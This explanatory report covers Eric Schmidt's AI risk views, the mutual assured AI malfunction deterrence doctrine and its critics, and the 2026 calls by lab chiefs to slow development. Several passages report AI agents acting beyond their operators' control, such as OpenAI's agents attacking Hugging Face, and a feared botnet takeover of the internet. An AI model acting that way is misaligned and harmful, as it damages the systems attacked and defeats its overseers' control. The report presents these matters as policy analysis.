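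They argue mainly against an all-out government race to superintelligence. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a new Manhattan Project to build AGI. Fortune (2025) reported their objection that such a project could provoke a conflict between superpowers. The paper says the project's supporters assume that "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone) instead of acting to prevent it.

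The objection also applies to companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that some of the world's most powerful corporations already finance several "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival would have the same reasons to fear a company's superintelligence. If the argument is right, the laboratories are potential targets even without a government programme.

Schmidt and his co-authors don't want the standoff to be permanent. They hope that wealth from AI will improve relations between the great powers, who could then supervise a slow attempt at superintelligence together and share the benefits. They suggest limiting the risk of losing control to the level that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept for the risk that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, which was at most three in a million. Physicists could calculate that risk from known reactions, but nobody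 has a comparable way to calculate the risk from superintelligence. In practice, the limit would probably rule out any attempt for a long time.

### What was Schmidt's part in the paper?

Schmidt is the second of the paper's three authors, and he helped present its argument to the public. He and Dan Hendrycks published an article in *Time* on 6 March 2025, "The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI". In his TED interview that April, and again at the Washington event in June, he described the danger of a rival six months behind.

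Hendrycks has done more to explain the paper in detail. He discussed it with Wright on the day it came out and with Frazier two weeks later. In September 2025 he answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which Schmidt did not co-write. The Center for AI Safety's political arm has also promoted the original paper, crediting all three men as co-authors.

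The 2025 paper introduces MAIM as a new concept, though Goldman traces the doctrine to *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book that Schmidt wrote with the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In an undated talk that Jaworek describes for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Schmidt referred to the book and then said with alarm that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". He had evidently been looking for such a theory before he signed the paper, but that doesn't show how much of MAIM he devised.

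## Would the threat of sabotage keep states from racing to superintelligence?

By mid-April 2025, researchers from three institutes had published critiques of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They accepted that rival powers might want to sabotage each other's attempts at superintelligence, but doubted that the threat would reliably prevent a race. The first critique came from RAND, an American institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat was credible and warned that it could make war more likely. Wildeford, writing with Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed the ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The third critique was *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis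 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all three that September.

### A worked example

The disagreement is partly about probabilities, and a small model shows how much the answer depends on them. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these authors.

Suppose a state gains 100 if it builds superintelligence, loses 50 if a rival stops it, and gets 0 if it doesn't race. The rival has a 90% chance of detecting the project and, if it does, an 80% chance of sabotaging it successfully. The project therefore fails 72% of the time and succeeds 28% of the time. On average, racing is worth 28 minus 36, or −8, so the state doesn't race.

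If the chance of detection falls to 50%, the project fails only 40% of the time. Racing is then worth 60 minus 20, or 40, so the state races. With these payoffs, the threat deters the state only if the chance of failure is above two thirds. A rival whose sabotage works 80% of the time would have to detect more than five projects in six.

Other changes to the first case also matter:

| Change | Value of racing | What the state does |
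|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | Holds back |
| The rival attacks only 90% of the projects it detects | 2.8 | Races |
| Half of the sabotaged projects recover and succeed later | 28 | Races |
| Sabotage costs the state no more than giving up would | 28 | Races |
| Each attack has a 5% chance of starting a war that costs the state 1,000 | −53 | Holds back |

The model leaves out a great deal. It treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although the rival will weigh the dangers of attacking against those of waiting. It assumes that the winner keeps control of its superintelligence. It also assumes that leaders care only about average results, whereas a cautious leader might turn down a gamble even if its average result was favourable.

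The most important omission is probably the fear that a rival will win. Suppose a state that holds back has a 20% chance of losing the race, an outcome worth −50, and that racing would remove this danger. Holding back is then worth −10, so racing, at −8, looks slightly better. Abecassis wrote for MIRI that stakes this high would give governments an extraordinarily strong motive to race if they thought a rival might win.

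### Could a rival see the project?

Jason Ross Arnold made the most detailed case that the threat of sabotage might not prevent a race, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of training data, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less money and hardware than American companies were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

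R1 roughly caught up with the best American models but did not leap ahead, so the episode is good evidence that governments can miss a cheap advance but weak evidence that a country could reach superintelligence unnoticed.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and let China get to superintelligence first. Governments could make both mistakes more likely by spreading false information about their progress. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can watch a project can often steal from it. A government that expects an attack may decide to strike first, which gives its rival a reason to strike even earlier.

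Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think governments that can't see each other's projects clearly would be more likely to attack by mistake, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates these dangers, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone, because a government that expects its rivals to miss half of all secret projects still has good reason to start one.

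Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis pointed out that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI projects or things unrelated to AI, and he expects states to resist that kind of blackmail.

The people who run a project may not know what their systems are doing, as OpenAI found in July 2026 with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would usually know even less.

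### When would an attack be justified?

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis thinks this red line comes too late. If those systems can produce a decisive weapon quickly, rival states have very little time to notice, decide and act.

He also thinks a government could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can then add to the model's abilities after training, in ways they didn't foresee. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, but China wouldn't have had an obvious reason to act in any of the months between.

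Hendrycks and Khoja replied that under most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argued that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a limit, but think governments could clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through mild sabotage.

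The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Everyone would recognise a blackout caused by foreign hackers as an attack, even if they disagreed about the right response, but automated AI research looks like ordinary business, and several companies openly pursue it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay by Delaney that weighs both sides, gives a closer parallel. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot.

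Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor and stop, but governments would also give up or delay some benefits of AI well short of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier limits, and say the inspections they propose could help enforce them.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

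Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice if hackers interfere. They can then go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. Physical damage may also be limited. Abecassis noted that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit.

Abecassis had also watched tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He hadn't seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admitted his sample was small. Players also know nobody will die if they miscalculate, so these games are only modest evidence about real governments.

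The RAND critics argued that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. If this were entirely true, the loss from sabotage in the worked example would fall from 50 to zero, and any chance of success would make racing worthwhile. But the objection is overstated, because a state that holds back keeps the money it would have spent and the data centres an attack might have destroyed. It can also keep its ordinary AI industry, since MAIM is meant to prevent only destabilising projects.

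Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage only has to delay superintelligence. They hope to hold it off for some years, until governments agree on a safer arrangement with inspections, and they compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, and the threat might persuade it to avoid the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research.

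A delay matters most in a close race. If China is only about six months behind the United States, as Schmidt thinks, a six-month setback to the American program could erase its lead and much of the reason for racing. But if both countries delay each other equally, the gap between them stays the same.

If delays aren't enough to deter a government, its rivals might threaten to punish it by attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis considers this far more dangerous than threatening the project itself, because it is more likely to lead to a war that neither side can control.

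### Could governments disperse or bury their computers?

A government that expects sabotage can make its projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it could train models across many sites, build underground or move work to another data centre after an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay that restates the RAND critique, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

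Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable than that. The largest data centres are difficult to put underground because they produce so much heat. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country that tried to protect everything might fall behind because of the time and effort involved. If it went ahead anyway, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions and could justify harsher measures.

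These arguments are strongest while training depends on a few enormous sites. A supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that a state could escape the arrangement by dispersing, hiding or fortifying its computers, or by threatening all-out retaliation. The commenter thought this was unimportant for now, because security was lax and there were few advanced data centres, but that governments would eventually have to deal with it.

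Mazarr draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could gain by attacking them. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching them closely and continuing to invest so that neither fell far behind. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller also co-wrote the original RAND critique.

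The advice conflicts because the two camps expect superintelligence to arrive in different ways. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, with no moment when one country could suddenly dominate the other. If he is right, protecting data centres threatens nobody. But if automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the same protection looks like preparation for a race.

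### Would strikes start a war?

The threat of sabotage can fail because the saboteur fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy review as allowing for a nuclear strike in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. A missile attack would be riskier still. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles that could hit American data centres and that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear, so Washington might respond before it knew whether the attack was nuclear.

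In the worked example, adding a small chance of a terrible war made racing much less attractive. But that chance should also make the rival less willing to attack, and if the rival would never attack, its threat is empty. Deterrence works only if the state that wants to race fears the consequences of an attack more than its rival does.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

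The RAND critics feared that constant suspicion would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They argue that MAIM makes war less likely because it replaces sudden attacks with a ladder of responses that both sides understand. They expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as the stakes become clearer, just as governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

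Mazarr thinks this misunderstands the Cold War. He argues that peace held because neither superpower could gain by attacking first, since the other could always hit back. Under MAIM, each side would constantly be ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on striking first, and say critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of a system built on retaliation. Their reply addresses the complaint about the analogy, but it also means the long success of nuclear deterrence is not much evidence for MAIM.

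### How likely is it to work?

Delaney has put numbers on the argument, taking the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

1. There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
3. If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

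Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result would be 39% if each figure were ten points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can look plausible at every stage and still probably fail. Delaney's 25% is only the chance that MAIM slows AI down. The arrangement would then have to last for years without either country starting a secret project.

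The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a similar difficulty. It models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by neglecting safety. When the benefit of being first exceeds the risks governments perceive, both are likely to speed up, even if both would be better off keeping to the normal pace. Cooperation becomes more stable when governments take the risks more seriously. In the basic version of the model, exactly one country always gets AGI and neither can sabotage the other, so the model is more useful for explaining why countries race than for testing MAIM.

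Root (2026) did include sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, the United States and China would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other regardless of what its rival does, so both do. The incentives to compete get stronger when he adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intend.

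Root's result supports Hendrycks and Schmidt's claim that rivals would want to sabotage each other, but it counts against their hope that the threat alone would prevent a race. It also matches what Abecassis saw in the tabletop exercises, where sabotage did not stop the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, and adds that they would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects.

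Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, an exercise whose teams represent governments and technology companies. Government teams that think they are losing sometimes go further than sabotage and use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system.

Telling leaders about superintelligence may make such attacks more likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, studied what might push a state towards war over AGI. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM depends on that belief, so efforts to make the deterrent work could also increase the danger it is supposed to prevent.

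### Have governments adopted the idea?

No government appears to have made MAIM its policy. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

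Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, which makes preventive war less likely but leaves policymakers unprepared for AI that nobody can control. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that national security analysts in both countries understand the argument, but analysts don't set policy.

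In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. He wasn't responding to MAIM, but his position is hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which both countries accept limits on their most advanced projects.

China's global action plan for AI, published in 2025, calls for international cooperation on developing and regulating the technology. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, doubts that such rules would do much to reduce the rivalry. It expects them to hurt the United States more than China, because it thinks China tends to take the benefits of agreements and avoid the obligations.

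In 2025, Abecassis asked why no threats or sabotage were visible yet, beyond export controls, if rivals have such strong reasons to stop each other. One reason may be that leaders don't yet believe superintelligence is close. Another may be that some sabotage has begun in secret. Outsiders can't rule that out, but a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

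## Can Schmidt's warnings be squared with support for winning the AI race?

Schmidt's warnings are compatible with wanting to win the AI race if the country in front is willing to give up some of its lead when a system looks dangerous. He doesn't appear to have said that it should do this. Most of the policies he has backed would speed up AI development, and he has opposed or avoided proposals to slow it down.

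### Why did he oppose the 2023 pause?

In April 2023 the Australian Financial Review asked Schmidt about the open letter calling for a six-month halt. He opposed the halt "because it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. But he also said that concerns about AI "could be understated", because language models behave in ways nobody understands as they get bigger.

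Schmidt wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible and agree on voluntary guidelines. Government would be "clumsy", he said, because so few officials understood AI, and "you don't rush in unless you understand what you're doing." But he had just said that developers didn't understand their own models either, and he worried about a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. A month later he was still arguing that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave the job to the big technology companies, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*.

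Schmidt's objection to the pause, which was about China, was better than Gates's objection that criminals wouldn't stop, because Chinese companies, unlike most criminals, could train large models of their own. But the Chinese companies were behind. Prakash notes that Baidu's chatbot disappointed investors so badly in March 2023 that the company lost $3 billion in market value. Schmidt said in October 2026 that China used to be one or two years behind. If that was roughly the gap in 2023, a six-month pause that only American companies observed would have reduced their lead by between a quarter and a half, which is a real loss but would still have left the United States ahead.

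### Money, chips and electricity

Schmidt had already been advising the government to compete harder. The national security commission he chaired recommended in 2021 that Washington double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to declare that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The commission therefore supported competition with a few firm limits, much as Schmidt has done since.

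More recently he has concentrated on electricity. He told Congress in April 2025 that the energy system would become "the Achilles heel of our AI ambitions". He forecast a shortage of 92 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about 60 nuclear power stations. In *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026), an article for Fortune, he wrote that the industry expected about 16 gigawatts of new data centre capacity that year, but only about 5 gigawatts of generation were under construction.

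Schmidt proposes building data centres next to their own power stations, so that households don't pay for upgrades to the grid. He has an interest in this because he chairs Bolt, which is developing such sites in West Texas, as Blum (2026) reported for Fortune. The article covers electricity bills and American leadership but doesn't mention any danger from the AI that the new power would run.

A shortage of electricity slows AI down without anybody agreeing to a pause. Schmidt wants to end the shortage, and he hasn't proposed another way to slow AI down. But his design would make the off switch he talks about more practical. A remote data centre with its own power station is easier to cut off than one that shares a supply with a city, and the deterrence paper he co-wrote recommends remote sites for a similar reason. The advantage is smaller if the site also has a backup grid connection, which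 Schmidt lists as a benefit.

### China and free models

In the March 2026 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Schmidt said China was already winning in cheap robots because its electric car industry makes the same kind of motors. He thought America had been wrong to let China dominate electric cars and didn't want it to lose the robot industry the same way.

Schmidt sees a different contest in AI models. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and he was impressed that they had kept up despite American limits on the chips they can buy. By October he was worried that China could come to dominate the market. According to Internetua, he said in his interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund that free Chinese models are almost the only way for poorer countries to get modern AI.

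The obvious way for American companies to win customers in poorer countries is to give away good models too. But nobody can shut down a model once its weights are public, so giving away the most capable models would mean losing that control. Schmidt has also wanted to limit the spread of powerful systems since at least 2024. He could support giving away only weaker models, but they would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones.

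### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 Schmidt signed an open letter from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. The passage that Sunil quotes begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories thought this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They expected risks, "including large-scale job displacement", but also opportunities such as much higher living standards. They wrote that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people.

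Schmidt signed the letter alongside Clark of Anthropic, the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio signed too, as did Yann LeCun, another pioneer of today's AI, who has long dismissed Bengio's fears that people will lose control of it. The two could agree because the letter is about the economy. The quoted passages contain no call to build AI more slowly, so a supporter of the race could sign without changing position.

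Signing the letter suggests that Schmidt has changed his mind about when governments should act. In 2023 he wanted them to wait until they understood the technology, whereas Anton Korinek, the University of Virginia economist who organised the letter, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

### "We talk about all the negatives"

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states approved 43 of 44 measures to restrict data centres, with an average of 75% in favour, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026). Analysts told Curi that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of delay.

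Schmidt blamed the industry's message in an interview with Axios. His remark there became the headline of TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits’* (2026), and he added, "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives." TechRadar's writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, replied that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini, so they can judge the benefits for themselves and can like a chatbot while still objecting to what comes with it.

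Schwartz is more convincing here, partly because Schmidt had made much the same point himself. In his March article, Schmidt wrote that many Americans believed AI was raising their electricity bills, and that the backlash is hard to reverse if people think a technology "is being built on their backs". He wanted companies to change how they powered their data centres, and advertising can't make that change. The voters were also deciding about buildings, so fear of self-improving AI probably had little to do with the result.

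The remark is also odd because Schmidt himself talks about the negatives. He has warned of AI that hacks into a hospital for electricity and of rivals bombing each other's data centres. If he still thinks the dangers may be understated, the industry should be talking about them more. He might answer that it should talk more about both the dangers and the benefits, and he did sound hopeful speaking to graduates at the University of Arizona earlier in the year. Fore reports that he compared AI to a rocket ship and told them, "you do not ask which seat. You just get on." Some of the students booed when he brought up AI.

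### Has he answered the calls to slow down?

Schmidt doesn't seem to have responded to the sitting chief executives who called for slower development in September 2026. One of them, Amodei, described AI's exponential growth as a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*).

Schmidt's closest statement on this came in the March interview, six months before those calls. "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down," he said, and he wanted the country to do "whatever it takes" to win. He preferred to talk about shaping AI and not crossing certain lines. He gave harm to children as an example, since some teenagers had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

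In the Norwegian interview that autumn, according to Internetua, Schmidt contrasted the American approach of moving as fast as possible and fixing mistakes along the way with European rules that he said made large AI start-ups impossible. That sounds like a preference for speed, though the account is a paraphrase. The same month, he told the San Francisco conference that the United States and China should cooperate. Cooperation could include a joint slowdown, but he isn't reported to have proposed one.

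### A consistent reading

A defender of Schmidt could put his views together like this:

1. No government or company can stop AI on its own, so somebody will build more powerful systems.
2. It is better for a democracy to lead, because the leader's values will shape the systems that other countries use.
3. Countries can compete in robots, chips and electricity without rushing to superintelligence, and the threat of sabotage should deter anyone who tries to build it recklessly.
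4. If a system gets out of hand anyway, its makers should switch it off.

Schmidt's warnings don't contradict his support for winning the AI race. A carmaker can try to outsell its rivals and still recall a faulty model. Schmidt expressed both views in the same undated interview for the Sydney Dialogue, a security conference. He called China the greatest commercial adversary of his lifetime and said it was "important that democracy wins". His advice about AI systems was that "when they're doing their own thing, we unplug them." Both remarks are in ChannelNews' *Ex-Google Boss Says We Will Need To ‘Unplug’ AI*.

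The third step is the hardest to find in his public statements. The deterrence paper distinguishes ordinary competition from a race to superintelligence, which it treats as a provocation. But in March Schmidt observed that American companies focus more on AGI and superintelligence than Chinese ones do. He said this was "fine", though rivals who took the paper seriously would disagree.

### How long would anyone have to use the switch?

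The strongest objection to this position is that racing leaves less time to act on a warning. Suppose an American laboratory sees signs that a model is improving itself in ways nobody can follow, and stops. If a Chinese laboratory were six months behind, the Americans would have about six months to investigate before it caught up. After that, they would have to persuade China to stop too, or resume work whether or not they had solved the problem.

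The best argument for having a lead is therefore that it gives a country time. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still be first, but only if it is willing to use its lead that way. Schmidt opposed a six-month pause even in 2023, when the United States was probably more than six months ahead. By October 2026 he thought the lead was down to about six months, so the same pause would use up all of it.

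Even a short emergency takes up a large share of six months. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold more than five weeks after the company began shutting down the July agents. Those agents weren't improving themselves, and investigating a system that was doing so might take far longer.

Schmidt could reply that slowing down wouldn't give America more time, because China would get there first. This is a serious objection to stopping alone for a long time, but less convincing against shorter delays. Internetua reports his estimate that a leading model takes about six months to build and two to test. If American laboratories tested their next model for four months instead of two, they would still release it well before China had an equivalent. The lead would disappear only if each delay also held up the next model, and even then only after three such delays.

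Internetua also mentions that Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they depend heavily on it, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have no newer models to learn from. They could still make their own discoveries, as DeepSeek did, but a pause would not "simply" benefit China.

A laboratory that tests for longer would lose ground mainly to its American rivals, which are much less than six months behind. Schmidt says Anthropic and OpenAI compete far more fiercely than Apple's Mac and the PC did. A rule that applied to every American developer would address that pressure without China's agreement. It would reduce the American lead over China somewhat, but no developer could get ahead of its American rivals by skipping tests. Schmidt's worry about a race to the bottom is a good argument for such a rule.

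### Statements that fit neither reading

Some of what Schmidt says makes little sense as either a careful plan or simple enthusiasm for the race. In March he said that AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". He probably meant that nobody can stop the whole field, which is consistent with switching off one system but doesn't explain what happens when the next company builds the same thing. If he meant it literally, an off switch would be useless, and winning would be worth much less because the winner couldn't control its AI either.

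In the same interview, the host Peter Diamandis asked Schmidt whether he still thought the world might need a modest disaster, like the one at Chernobyl, before it took AI safety seriously. Schmidt said yes, but stressed that he was describing what might happen, not endorsing it. He imagined a biological or nuclear attack that AI had helped to cause, "hopefully a small one", after which American and Chinese leaders would meet and agree that they faced the same problem. "My sense is that will happen, but I don't know when," he said.

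Schmidt would have no reason to bring this up if he only wanted to win. A plan for emergencies should have the leaders meet before the attack, because an outbreak of an engineered pathogen may not stay small. Schmidt wants the two countries to cooperate, and he said in March that he runs an informal group that discusses AI safety every week. He hasn't explained how that cooperation would work while the United States does whatever it takes to win.

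## What do the chief executives now in office say about the same risks?

The leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that morning, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had agreed with him by the evening. Schmidt has not asked for a slowdown, and Gates had written less than three weeks earlier that he didn't expect anyone to produce a credible plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia rejected slower development within days.

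### Why did Amodei call for a slowdown?

Amodei had been warning about AI all year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page January essay in which he saw a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In September he went further and asked the laboratories, including his own, to slow down.

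In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that laboratories should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

The second was the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. It did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with the same bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability. Hugging Face shut the agents out in about two days, so agents would have to get far better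 at surviving a counter-attack before they could hold the whole internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, which laboratories and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the same sort of access as its staff. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
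2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for rivals to agree to hold back.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

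He called this "pacing". Laboratories would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei thought that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. Gates had objected to it because of criminals and Schmidt because of China, but Amodei argued that nobody could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good point about laboratory research, but it is less convincing about institutions, since governments could have spent the six months setting up the inspections and safety standards that he now wants in a hurry.

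Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In October, Schmidt estimated that lead at about six months. If he is right, slowing down within that lead could provide only a quarter to a half of the time Amodei wants, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China or a bigger lead.

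Anthropic is trying for both. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on Washington to stop selling the most advanced chips to China on the day the essay came out. Losing those chips would probably hold China back, but it would also give Beijing a reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.

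### Nine hours on a Saturday

AI safety was already national news that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Seven weeks before elections, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act.

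*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk, whose laboratory xAI is now called SpaceXAI, quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz calls this a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, although he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

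At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, the fourth laboratory, wrote that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment."

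Two well-known investors suspected a commercial motive. Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they were after regulatory capture (rules that favour the companies being regulated) or were trying to influence the election. His test is reasonable for anything a company can do alone but less fair for joint limits, since rivals that agree to hold back may break competition law.

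In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) identified distrust as a related obstacle. Most people agree that the industry needs oversight, but few trust either the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them.

### What did each of them promise?

Amodei and Altman made the only firm promise that day, which was to let embedded evaluators into their companies. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown* that the evaluators will have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this whether or not other companies did the same. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said how much it would slow down.

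Altman stressed that progress would still be rapid, but said that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He expected the delay to come from monitoring and from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's advice in March to do "whatever it takes" to win.

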